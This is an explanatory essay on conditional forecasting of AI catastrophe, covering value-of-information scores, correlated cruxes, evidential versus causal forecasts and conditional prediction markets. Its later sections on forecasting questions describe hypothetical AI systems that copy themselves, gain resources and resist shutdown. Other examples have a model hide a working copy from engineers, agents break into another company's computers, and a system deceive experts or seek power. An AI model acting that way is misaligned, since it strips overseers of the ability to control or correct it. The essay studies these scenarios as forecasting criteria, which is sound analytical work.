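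The same scores can show whether a forecaster exaggerates the importance of cruxes. VOI is an expected improvement in log score, so researchers can compare it with the actual improvement. Across several hundred short-range questions, they can measure how much better the forecast conditional on the crux's outcome scored than the same forecaster's overall forecast. If a model's forecasts imply an average VOI of 0.0045 but its score improves by only 0.001, the model is overreacting to the cruxes. If its score gets worse, it would have forecast better by ignoring them.

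*CruxBench* includes a similar test. Three small models forecast the ultimate questions with and without being told how a crux had turned out. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, their average Brier score fell from 0.198 to 0.176 (lower is better). Cruxes from each of the eight models helped at least slightly. But these forecasters were told what had happened, and a model may find it harder to imagine that an event has happened, as Kaufman conceded people do.

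Coherence checks can use both branches, and researchers can run them immediately. A model can give P(U), P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C) in four separate sessions, and the law of total probability shows whether they fit together. (The 2023 debate had no such check, because participants never gave P(U|not C) themselves.)

For example, suppose a model gives C a 20% chance and U an 18% chance, and the correct conditional forecasts are 50% for U given C and 10% for U without C. If the model gives the probabilities of "U and C" and "U and not C" instead, its answers will be 10% and 8%. These are inconsistent with its overall forecast of 18%, which should lie between the two conditional forecasts. One simpler check is whether the chance of a catastrophe from any cause is at least as high as the chance of one from AI, as it is in all of AIRO's published medians.

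Passing these checks does not make a forecast accurate. A model's forecasts could be coherent whether it gave extinction a probability of 0.01% or 50%.

### Whether accuracy carries over

AI systems are now very good at ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, one system matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup in early September.

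Earlier claims of this kind were often weaker than they looked. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* discusses a claim that a model beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The model's score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's, before a statistical correction that nobody applied to the crowd. Some answers may also have leaked into the articles the model read. A live competition like the Metaculus Cup doesn't have that problem, because nobody knows the answers yet.

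But winning such a competition is weak evidence of skill at conditional forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier. They did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional question meant. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters and wouldn't guess how they compared with the average intelligent person. A benchmark that should give a better answer is due within months.

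The institute is also trying the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. They can therefore measure what would have happened otherwise, which is impossible with real events. Alexander admits that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but hopes that the drop in accuracy from ordinary questions to conditional ones will be similar in both.

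Until those results arrive, AIRO's factor of 1.42 is the least reliable of its published numbers. Models have done badly on the kind of question it comes from, and nobody can score forecasts of the outcome it concerns.

### Forecasts that repeat other forecasts

Models learn from text that people wrote, and AIRO's models also search the web before each forecast. They can presumably find Carlsmith's premises, the expert panel's medians and many published P(doom) estimates. A forecast of 6% might then be a summary of what people have already said, in which case combining it with their estimates would count the same opinions twice.

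The published figures suggest that the models may be drawing on earlier human estimates. Their medians are well above those of the 2026 panel but close to those of the AI experts in 2022 at all three dates. This could be a coincidence, and the models' forecasts differ fivefold, so they are not all copying one number. The institute could test this by running the same models with every published estimate of AI risk removed from their search results. If the forecasts changed a lot, the models probably relied on those estimates. If the forecasts didn't change, the models might still have learned the estimates from their training data.

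Agreement among the models is also weak evidence, because four models from two companies share much of their training. In *CruxBench*, even models from six different families tended to write similar cruxes for the same question.

AI systems have no track record on extinction, but neither do human forecasters, so this problem is less specific to AI. Short-range accuracy is not obviously a better guide for models than it was for people in 2022. But a dashboard that publishes a figure of 0.47% every week may add to the false appearance of rigour that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

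Models do have a record on AI progress, and it is poor. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, which he counts among their failures. (Some of the experts he consulted don't think there is a real pattern.)

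If the models' forecasts of AI progress are still too low, their overall forecast of catastrophe is probably too low as well, but their conditional forecasts needn't be. Publishing both kinds of forecast lets a reader who expects the capabilities index to reach the models' 75th percentile use 0.67% for 2030 instead of 0.47%, provided the models interpreted the question correctly.

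## When cruxes are correlated

Nearly all the conditional forecasts so far assume one event at a time, such as rapid AI progress or a finding by METR. But by 2030, forecasters will know the answers to dozens of crux questions, and what one answer means may depend on the others. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked anyone in the 2023 debate for a forecast that assumed several cruxes at once, so they can't say how the cruxes interact or how much people would change their forecasts if several surprising things happened.

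Adding up the single scores does not reliably fill this gap. For the concerned group, the median scores of the 36 questions about 2030 add up to about 16% of what an oracle could tell them, but knowing all 36 answers could be worth much less or much more than that.

### Why the scores don't add up

Suppose a second evaluator tests AI systems for self-copying and always reaches the same verdict as METR. Alice's question about self-copying AI gave her 2.08% of the information an oracle could give. A question about the second evaluator's verdict would also score 2.08%, but after reading one report she would learn nothing from the other. The ten-minute and one-hour versions of the METR question are close to this case, and both count towards the debate's 16%.

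The opposite error is harder to spot. A forecaster might think the danger comes from one superpower gaining a decisive lead in AI. Her two cruxes are whether the United States automates AI research by 2030 and whether China does. She gives each an even chance and treats them as independent. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 39% if only one country succeeds and at 1% if both succeed or both fail, so her overall forecast is 20%.

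News about the United States alone would leave her forecast at 20%, because China would still be equally likely to match it or not. The same is true of news about China. Each crux therefore has a value of information (VOI) of zero on its own, but learning the answers to both would move her forecast to 1% or 39%, a VOI of 27.6% of the maximum.

The correct way to add is to score the second crux on the assumption that the first answer is already known:

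VOI(C₁ and C₂) = VOI(C₁) + average VOI of C₂ once C₁ is known

With the two evaluators, the second term is zero. With the two superpowers, the first term is zero and the second contains everything.

In a milder and probably more common case, the danger requires two conditions. Suppose powerful AI and good safeguards each have an independent 50% chance of arriving, and catastrophe has a 40% chance if powerful AI arrives without good safeguards and a 1% chance otherwise. The table compares the three pairs, with all scores as a percentage of the maximum.

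| Pair of cruxes | Each alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators who always agree | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Powerful AI; good safeguards | 17.5% | 34.9% | 38.4% |
| US automates research; China does | 0% | 0% | 27.6% |

Adding the scores gives nearly the right answer in the middle row. Extreme cases like the last row are presumably rare, because they occur only when a forecaster's reactions cancel out almost exactly.

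They are also easy to miss. McCaslin and colleagues note that nobody can tell whether the joint value of two conditions is more or less than the sum of their separate values without knowing how the conditions are related. Ten of the 25 alignment questions from their interviews combined two themes, eight with "and" and two with "or". No interviewee or question writer used "one or the other but not both", the form of the superpower example.

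### Whether near-term cruxes explain the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the events they asked about for 2030 do not explain most of the disagreement over AI risk. Their evidence is that no single crux explains more than about 5–10% of it, but that doesn't establish how much all the cruxes would explain together.

In principle, disagreement about how cruxes are correlated could account for the whole difference between two forecasts. Two forecasters might both accept the superpower story, including the even chances and the forecasts of 1% if the rivals both succeed or both fail and 39% if only one succeeds. One forecaster expects the rivals to stay level and thinks there is a 95% chance that both will succeed or both will fail. The other expects one rival to pull ahead and puts that chance at only 5%. Their forecasts of catastrophe would be 2.9% and 37.1%.

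These two people agree on the probability of each crux, and neither would change their forecast after learning just one answer. Each crux on its own would therefore score zero for both information and convergence. Yet they would agree completely once they knew both answers. They disagree only about whether the two events tend to occur together, which a question about just one of them can't reveal.

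Nothing in the debate suggests that its participants disagreed in quite this way, and the published scores don't suggest a hidden convergence either. If we ignore the problems with adding and total the median scores for how much each 2030 question would shrink the disagreement, the questions that would shrink it come to about 26% and those that would widen it to about −30%. The sum is slightly negative but no more reliable than the 16% for information. Only forecasts that assume several answers at once could show what the cruxes explain together.

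### The cost of asking about every combination

A set of n yes-or-no cruxes has 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers. Four cruxes give 16, ten give 1,024, and the debate's 33 short questions give about 8.6 billion. A forecaster who spent one minute on each of those 8.6 billion combinations would need about 16,000 years.

A conditional tree saves work by leaving out most combinations of events. In McCaslin and colleagues' teaching example, learning that someone is vaccinated halves the estimated chance that they are infected, and then learning that they were exposed multiplies it by 3.5. The second figure is already conditional on vaccination, so it doesn't matter whether vaccinated people tend to avoid exposure. In the interviews, three events along one path likewise needed three conditional forecasts instead of eight, but the tree has no forecasts for futures in which the first event happens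 and the second doesn't.

A fuller Bayesian network covers every combination by assuming that most events affect one another only indirectly. For ten cruxes, a complete description takes 1,023 probabilities for the combinations and 1,024 forecasts of catastrophe. If each crux depends directly on at most two others, and catastrophe on only three, 48 numbers are enough. The number is smaller only because the modeller leaves out links, and each omission is a claim about the world. For example, a modeller who leaves out the link between two warning signs with the same cause will count one piece of evidence twice.

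The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project started by mapping the links between the main hypotheses in the debate, such as those about how AI might reach human level and how quickly it would then improve. Two people can use such a map to find where they disagree before either estimates a probability. They still have to estimate the probabilities to find out how much each link matters.

### The survey of sixteen scenarios

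McCaslin and colleagues asked about every combination of the four cruxes that their superforecasters had found most informative. The two for 2030 were administrative disempowerment (AI shutting many people out of banking, voting or travel) and the pathogen finding. The two for 2050 were a million deaths from AI with an ineffective response, and an attempt to disable a power-seeking system.

Seven superforecasters took part between February and May 2024. They estimated the probability of each of the 16 scenarios and the chance of extinction from AI if it came true. The spreadsheet showed them their earlier answers and the overall forecast that their new ones implied, and their scenario probabilities had to add up to 100%. Such checks were needed even for single cruxes, where forecasters had often started by giving a higher probability to extinction and the crux both happening than to extinction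 happening at all.

The researchers averaged the answers across people, which gave an overall extinction risk of 0.94%.

| What happens | Multiple of the overall risk | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.3 | about 0.3% |
| The pathogen finding and the million deaths | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| All four | 10.7 | about 10% |

These results show that multiplying single-crux figures together can greatly overstate their combined effect. In the main survey, the four events, considered one at a time, raised the superforecasters' risk estimates by average factors of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Treating the events as separate pieces of evidence and multiplying these factors gives about 1,400, which would raise the main survey's average estimate of 0.25% to roughly 350%. When superforecasters considered the events jointly, the factor was 10.7.

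Overlap between the cruxes is only part of the reason. The factors of 13.4 and 23.2 are averages of each person's ratio, so one person who would raise their forecast a hundredfold can dominate them. The factor of 10.7 is a ratio of group averages.

The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that the pathogen finding and the million deaths would both happen. In the earlier surveys, they had given the finding about a 39% chance and the deaths about 6%. The chance of both would be about 2.3% if the two events were independent, and 6% if the deaths never happened without the finding. The superforecasters seem to have treated the events as almost independent.

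Even four of the sceptics' best cruxes together, two of which run to 2050, would probably leave much of the disagreement between the two sides in place. By the survey's estimates, if all four alarming events happened, the superforecasters' average forecast would be about 10%, still below the 17% that the concerned experts gave without assuming any of them. If none happened, the superforecasters' average would fall to about 0.3%. The experts did not take part in this survey, but in the main one, the absence of a power-seeking incident alone would have lowered their forecast only to about 10%.

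The sample is very small, at seven people, and one of them affects the result more than all the others. That person had raised their overall forecast since the main survey from 1% to 4.2%, which contributes 0.6 points to the average. Another had moved from 0.1% to 0.4%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that both may have reacted to events in the meantime or to thinking through the scenarios.

The averaging method probably also raised the 0.94% figure. The published changes imply that the seven people's own forecasts average at most about 0.8%. The 0.94% comes from averaging the scenario probabilities and the extinction forecasts separately, which can combine one person's high probability for a scenario with another's high estimate of its danger.

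### A law that signals danger

Two cruxes often move together because something else causes both. A crux and the catastrophe itself can also share a cause, which makes even a single conditional forecast easy to misread. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a safety law that reduces the risk but passes mainly in futures where AI has become alarming.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be:

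| By 2030, AI looks | Chance | Chance that the law passes | Catastrophe with the law | Catastrophe without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 30% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Safe | 70% | 20% | 3% | 5% |

The law helps in both rows. But most of the futures in which it passes are alarming ones, so the chance of catastrophe given the law is

(0.3 × 0.8 × 30% + 0.7 × 0.2 × 3%) / 0.38 = 20%

where 0.38 is the overall chance that the law passes. Without the law, the same calculation gives 8.4%, and the overall forecast is 12.8%. A forecaster who heard that the law had passed should therefore become more worried.

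To find the law's effect, we have to keep the chance of an alarming future at 30% whether or not the law passes. The risk is then 11.1% if the law always passes and 15.5% if it never does. Passing the law therefore reduces the risk by 4.4 points, even though the risk forecast conditional on the law passing is almost 12 points higher than the forecast conditional on it not passing.

Philosophers and statisticians call the 20% and 8.4% forecasts "evidential" because they include whatever else we would learn from the law's passing, and they call the 11.1% and 15.5% forecasts "causal".

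Participants in the debate had to give the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". That wording allows both readings, but most participants seem to have given evidential forecasts. One sceptic, for instance, thought explosive growth "could indicate major AI influence" and therefore poor controls, not that growth was dangerous in itself.

On the METR question, Wesley, one of the concerned, wrote that catastrophe "seems less likely in worlds where this happens". James, a sceptic, expected a positive finding to cause people to work harder on safeguards. Yael leaned towards calling the finding a bad sign but admitted to being "really confused". Because the answers mix what the finding would cause with what it would indicate, a group's median can't be a clean estimate of either.

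McCaslin and colleagues deliberately made the same choice. They allowed non-causal links in their trees, and their interviewers did not ask the experts which links they thought were causal.

### What a policymaker cannot infer

These are the concerned group's median forecasts of catastrophe for four events that a government might want to bring about:

| By 2030 | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
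| AI regulation | 18% | 27.8% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 9% | 21.8% |
| Public concern about AI | 25% | 20.5% |
| Required testing before deployment | 21% | 21% |

Regulation itself may account for only part of the ten-point drop in risk, though an official could easily credit it with all of it. Participants may have been reassured partly because a new law would be evidence about the government, for example that it was competent and took the danger seriously. If a reluctant government passed the same law to quiet its critics, the risk might hardly change. An international pause would be even stronger evidence, in this case that the major powers could cooperate, so much of the fall to 9% might be due to that cooperation.

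The third row is the only one in which the median is higher if the event happens. The public might become worried because something had gone wrong, and the worry could still lower the risk, so it doesn't follow that campaigners should keep quiet about AI. Three of the concerned participants had lowered their forecasts because people were taking AI more seriously.

The equal figures for testing also don't show that a testing requirement would have no effect. It might both reduce the risk and be a sign of dangerous systems, and these effects on the forecast could cancel out.

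The METR question is the clearest example of the mistake. The concerned group would be reassured if evaluators found no self-copying AI by 2030, but a government could guarantee that result by banning the evaluations, without making anyone safer. Evidential forecasts still suit an official who is only watching for signs of danger.

### Betting on conditional outcomes

Conditional prediction markets are one way to get such forecasts from people with money at stake. Traders bet on whether an outcome will happen if a condition is met, and they get their money back if it isn't. The price should therefore settle near the probability of the outcome given the condition. A government might hope to compare the price for passing a law with the price for rejecting it, and choose the safer option.

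However, the prices reflect what an event is evidence of as well as what it causes. Alexander gives the example of traders who expect a weak economy in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. They might think that Democratic policies hurt the economy, or that voters will turn to the Democrats because the economy is already doing badly and will go on doing badly. Well-informed traders would price catastrophe at 20% if the safety law passes and 8.4% if the law fails, so a government that followed the market would reject the law even though it reduces the risk.

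One remedy is to make some of the decisions at random. The government could announce a one-in-20 chance that it will decide by drawing lots, with bets standing only if it does. The result of a random draw doesn't depend on how alarming AI has become, so the prices should be 11.1% with the law and 15.5% without it. But the government has to actually follow the draw. If the chance of a draw is small, traders will nearly always get their money back, while a large chance requires the government to be ready to leave an important safety law to luck.

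A less drastic fix is to trade just before the vote, when everyone already knows whether AI looks alarming and traders would learn little more from the result. They would then compare 30% with 40%, or 3% with 5%, and the law would look helpful in either case. This works only if traders know what the legislators know, so a secret briefing about a dangerous system would bring the problem back.

Neither remedy gives traders much reason to study unlikely conditions. Suppose a trader finds a contract paying $1 that is ten cents too cheap. If the condition is certain to occur, she can expect to make ten cents. If the condition is the superforecasters' 2.8% scenario, with the pathogen finding and the million deaths, she can expect to make about a quarter of a cent, and her money could be tied up until 2050. Adding cruxes makes each combination less likely, so traders usually have the least incentive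 to study the combinations that have the fewest joint forecasts.

Alexander adds that refunds are a nuisance to administer and that conditional questions attract fewer customers than sports betting. AI forecasters don't need a payout, and companies such as FutureSearch and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts. The experts he spoke to did not like the idea of simply telling a model to answer the causal question. They pointed out that a model could build a causal forecast from many conditional ones, by adding possible common causes to the question and comparing futures that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no variables would mean 1,024 combinations, which a model could easily work through but a person could not.

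In the safety law example, one extra variable would be enough, because a model that forecast all four combinations of law and alarm would have the figures needed to calculate the 4.4-point benefit. With real policies, the person choosing the variables must include every important common cause and leave out the policy's own effects. If the law works by preventing accidents, for example, comparing only futures with the same number of accidents would hide its benefit. Alexander reports that at least one company already tries something like this, but no study has shown how well it works.

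## Badly defined cruxes and what events have shown so far

A conditional forecast is useful only if people can agree whether the condition has come true. Someone has to turn an idea such as "AI seeks power" into a question with a deadline and criteria, which forecasters call operationalisation. If the criteria are poor, the answer may not affect a forecaster's estimate, even though the idea behind the question matters a great deal.

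### Criteria that miss the idea

Both sides of the 2023 debate considered instrumental convergence important, but two questions about it had a median VOI of zero in both groups. One was the question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations. The other was whether at least 40% of a hypothetical panel of 100 evolutionary biologists, complex systems researchers, neuroscientists and anthropologists would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation.

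Neither question changed anyone's forecast, which is understandable. Gus, a sceptic, had already reviewed a paper claiming to show such behaviour, and thought more papers would only make people less willing to let AI act on its own. Anthropologists' opinions are even less relevant to how an AI system would behave. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect the wording was the problem, because related questions with more practical criteria, such as the METR question, did better.

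Another question was labeled "power-seeking", but its criteria required a model to show that it could deceive human experts over a sustained period. A model could do that without seeking power.

In a forum exchange with Blake, a moderator tried to find better wording and proposed asking about an AI system that is given a harmless task, such as booking a table for dinner, and then tries to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Blake called this "somewhat useful". He already thought such behaviour plausible, and he thought a limited incident might reduce the risk by raising the alarm. Real physical harm that continued or got worse would change his view more. Within a few messages, it became clear that his crux was whether people could stop the behaviour once it appeared, which neither of the original questions covered.

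Some cruxes' full criteria also differ from their short descriptions. "Escalating warning shots" doesn't require any deaths. An event that does $1 billion of damage within three days is enough if one that does $10 billion follows within three years. AI doesn't have to act by itself either. Under a clarification made in May 2023, a terrorist's AI-designed bioweapon would count. That clarification applied to the one-hour version, which may partly explain why the concerned group reacted so differently to the two versions.

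Some of the disagreement about explosive growth seems to come from one clause in the criteria, which excludes anything produced by AI that humans don't control. Stella, one of the concerned forecasters, concluded that a "yes" would mean people had learned to control very powerful AI, and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% in that case and 19.8% otherwise. Vincent, also concerned, treated growth simply as a sign of powerful AI and put the risk at 60% after a "yes" and 13.9% otherwise, so the two were partly forecasting the consequences of different events.

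The answer to the question about American regulation could depend on which version was used. The ten-minute version required the government to be implementing at least four of twelve proposed policies by 2030, while the one-hour version required at least five by the end of 2030.

| Median chance of "yes" | Four policies, ten minutes | Five policies, one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 36% |
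| Sceptics | 15% | 50% |

The sceptics' median more than tripled, even though five policies are harder to achieve than four. The extra time to think may explain this, as may the ambiguous deadline, since "by 2030" could mean the start or end of that year. The group that first considered regulation less likely than the other group did later considered it more likely.

### Different pictures of the same "yes"

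Even when a crux has clear criteria, two people may imagine different ways of meeting them. Rosenberg and colleagues credit this point to Alex Lawsen, who commented on their report. If both are asked to assume that an AI resists being shut down, a worried person might picture it defying powerful governments, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory result that only technically meets the criteria.

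Suppose that both would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% after an alarming "yes" and at 2% after a merely technical one. If s is the share of possible "yes" answers that a person expects to be alarming, their conditional forecast is:

P(U|C) = s × 30% + (1 − s) × 2%

The worried person thinks 80% of the cases that would count as the event would be alarming, and forecasts 24.4%. The sceptic thinks 5% would be, and forecasts 3.4%. Their forecasts differ by 21 points only because they expect different cases, and they would give the same forecast once they saw what had happened.

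Participants' comments on the METR question suggest that this happened in 2023:

- Kim, a sceptic, pictured an AI "virus" that nobody could detect or hunt down. Kim's forecast of catastrophe would have risen from 0.02% to 5%.
- Blake pictured an evaluator pressuring a model into suspicious behaviour under artificial conditions. It would barely have moved his forecast, and he would have given a far lower chance to a model doing the same things unprompted in the real world.
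- Ume, one of the concerned, pictured an obedient system showing its abilities on request, because nobody sensible would run such a test on a dangerous one. Ume's forecast would have fallen from 60% to 3%.

The published scores treat all three as reactions to one event. Asking separate questions about a technical "yes" and an alarming one would help, because much of the disagreement about consequences would become a disagreement about which event will happen, which later events can settle. As Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, better wording can't remove the problem entirely, because no description covers every detail that might matter.

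### Who decides the answer

Many of the 2023 questions depend on a panel's judgement, and some of those panels come from only one side of the debate. If experts from the concerned side judged that someone had solved alignment, a sceptic who distrusts them would learn little, and even a concerned participant would have to ask whether the experts were right.

Open Philanthropy's researchers have several of these jobs. They would decide whether AI was responsible for solving a famous mathematical problem, and which evaluators resemble METR. They would even decide whether AI had caused the existential catastrophe. For that, Rosenberg and colleagues specified a panel drawn half from staff who work on global health and half from staff who work on long-term risks, with more than 80% having to agree. Neither half could reach that threshold alone, since it takes more than 60% of each. But all the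 panellists would still come from the organisation that paid for the study. (If humanity were extinct, there would be no panel.)

The one-hour question on regulation had a better way to settle an unclear answer. A panel of experienced forecasters would decide, and each side would recommend half of its members.

One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. This avoids an argument over the definition of AGI, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as how the technology will develop.

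### The METR question in full

The METR question was the best convergent crux in the debate, and it has some of the most detailed criteria. The answer is "yes" if, by 31 December 2030, there is credible evidence that METR or a similar project has established that state-of-the-art AI models have three abilities:

- **Replication:** they can make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human intervention.
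- **Resources:** they can independently obtain the physical, digital or other resources they need to operate and replicate.
- **Avoiding deactivation:** they can successfully resist attempts to shut them down while operating outside a controlled environment.

The models must show these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulate it. Each evaluator sets its own standard for what counts as effective. If evaluators disagree, a panel tries to work out what most of them believe.

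In 2023, the concerned group's median forecast for a "yes" was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. Many of the participants' objections were that a "yes" might show very little. James, a sceptic, pointed out that the answer could be "yes" even if the abilities were very weak, no model used them in the wild and nobody was harmed. Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to announce that a model had technically met the criteria.

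Others thought a "yes" would be hard to get. Zoe, one of the concerned, expected shutdown to be the main obstacle, because copies running on rented servers leave records that investigators can follow, so the model would have to find other hardware, perhaps by hacking into it. The criteria also don't say exactly what the third ability requires. One reader of the study wondered whether an AI system could just rent servers from several companies and start a new copy whenever someone deleted an old one, or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters and run there. The second is much harder for a large model that needs specialised hardware.

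They also leave unclear whether one model must have all three abilities or three models could have one each. The third ability requires a model to operate outside a controlled environment, but the testing rules allow a close simulation, which is controlled by definition.

Evidence about these abilities can come from a government institute's tests, an evaluator's investigation of a real incident, or an AI company's disclosures. The table shows how the criteria apply to an invented example of each, and to the kind of test METR might run.

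| Invented example | Replication | Resources | Avoiding deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes an institute's self-copying tests, one task at a time | Probably met | Met only if the tests cover it | Unmet, as nobody tried to shut it down |
| Agents break into another company's computers until staff stop them | Unmet, unless they also planned to copy themselves | Partly met | Unmet, as staff stopped them |
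| A company reports that its model hid a working copy from engineers for a week | Probably met | Probably met | Disputed, as the engineers weren't trying to shut down a copy they didn't know about |
| A model does all three in an evaluator's realistic simulation | Probably met | Probably met | Disputed, as the setting was controlled |

None of the first three would be enough for a "yes". A serious break-in might alarm people far more than a simulation and still meet fewer of the criteria. An incident also counts only after a suitable evaluator draws a conclusion about the three abilities, and a company's own safety team might not qualify.

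The question can stay open until the end of 2030, but a forecaster can learn something before then if there has been no finding. Suppose Yael, who gave a finding a 31.5% chance, considered it equally likely at any time. If half the period passed with no finding, she should lower that chance to about 17% and her forecast of catastrophe from 22.9% to 21.3%. If she expected most of the danger to come near the end of the period, which seems reasonable when AI is improving, she should lower both by less.

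### Other questions from 2023

The next table lists five more of the debate's questions, each with a 2030 deadline. The percentages are each group's median estimate of the chance that the answer will be "yes".

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem | 10% | 20% | Possibly met |
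| Enforced international agreements pause AI capabilities research for at least six months | 5% | 3% | Open; a company's own pause would not count |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | Open; voluntary testing would not count |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Disputable; the criteria don't define "disable" |
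| The 2022 tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | Open until a new survey in 2030 |

The first entry rests on Alexander's list of forecasters' failures, which implies that an AI system has solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The debate's criteria still require a panel to agree that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system. If the panel agrees, the result will favour the sceptics, who thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did. But it would hardly affect the main dispute, because the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% with such a solution and 0.10% without it, and the concerned group's was slightly lower with it.

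The question about disabling an AI system covers much more than the emergency it seems to describe. The system only has to do one thing on a list that includes hacking, taking control of a bank account and trying to manipulate people into acting for it. A developer might then pause the system for two weeks, fix the fault and restart it. People would disagree about whether the developer had disabled the system or repaired it. That disagreement may partly explain the gap between the sceptics' 5% and the concerned group's 30%.

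Any score kept before 2030 will also be biased towards whoever gave higher probabilities, usually the concerned group. A question with a deadline can resolve "yes" early but can resolve "no" only after the deadline passes, so the first answers will all be "yes".

Suppose one person gives each of 30 events a 20% chance of happening by a deadline, another gives each a 5% chance, and two of the events happen. On the log score, the first person gains 0.60 over the second for each event that happens, and so leads by 1.20 until the deadline. The other 28 questions then resolve together. The second person gains 0.075 on each and finishes ahead by about 0.9.

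### Whether people updated as they had predicted

A conditional forecast is also a prediction about the forecaster's own later forecasts. If someone's beliefs are consistent, P(U|C) should equal the average of their later forecasts of U across all the futures in which C happens. Their forecast in any one of those futures may differ from that average because they will have learned other things by then.

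Rosenberg and colleagues found some signs that people are bad at predicting how their own forecasts will change. The concerned participants often expected to change their forecasts very little if governments adopted particular policies. Yet the three who lowered their forecasts because of the political response to AI did so before any of those policies had become law.

This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems. Many in the concerned group did expect political action to reassure them, since the group's median forecast was almost ten points lower with regulation than without it. The events of spring 2023 also differed from those in the questions, because a public statement by leading researchers is a different kind of news from a new law.

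Several of the other changes came from rereading the ultimate question. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55%, mainly because they gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive for some time. A sceptic raised their forecast after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died much later, then lowered it after working out that world output below $1 trillion would mean the deaths of about 85% of humanity. Another sceptic doubled their forecast only because most other people's were higher.

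The study lasted only eight weeks, so none of the published reasons mentions a crux that had been answered. By the time of McCaslin and colleagues' survey of 16 scenarios, two former sceptics had raised their forecasts about fourfold. Those changes don't provide a test either, because nobody had asked the two in advance how they would react to the events of those months or to the exercise itself.

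A proper test would be to ask the same people for new forecasts after a crux had an answer, and compare these with the forecasts they gave for that answer in 2023. One person's miss would prove little. If Ume moved from 60% to 40% after a positive METR finding, instead of to the predicted 3%, unrelated bad news might be the reason. The average miss over many people and questions would be better evidence, but the participants all see the same news, so even 22 of them give much less evidence than 22 independent cases. It would also help if each person had been asked in 2023 what they pictured as a "yes". Otherwise, someone whose forecast doesn't change can always say this wasn't the "yes" they had in mind.

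### What the 2022 forecasts got right

The tournament of 2022 has had more time to produce results. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, about five years earlier than its experts had expected and ten years earlier than its superforecasters had. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared the average probabilities that the two groups gave to this and to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks:

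| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. But the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. According to the institute's summary of the results, both overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters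 had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts on climate and on AI were mostly different people, so equal accuracy overall doesn't mean that the AI experts and the superforecasters did equally well on AI. The four results in the table are more relevant to AI than the result on the price of hydrogen.

### Why accuracy does not show who is right about extinction

The ratios in the table measure how strongly each result favours one group's expectations over the other's. After the Olympiad result, someone who had trusted both groups equally about AI progress should favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, which gives them a weight of 79%. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this treats the results as independent. All four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone.

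If this person applied the same weights to extinction, equal trust would give 1.7%, the average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. A weight of 79% on the experts would give 2.4%, and complete trust in them would give the maximum, 3%.

That calculation assumes that people who are right about benchmarks are also right about extinction. In the tournament, short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about extinction. There may be no relationship, or the data may be too poor to reveal one. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in skill to compare with their beliefs, and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

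A method can also score well and still be useless for forecasting extinction. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same algorithm would always predict that humanity will survive, so it would be right every year before an extinction but could never predict one.

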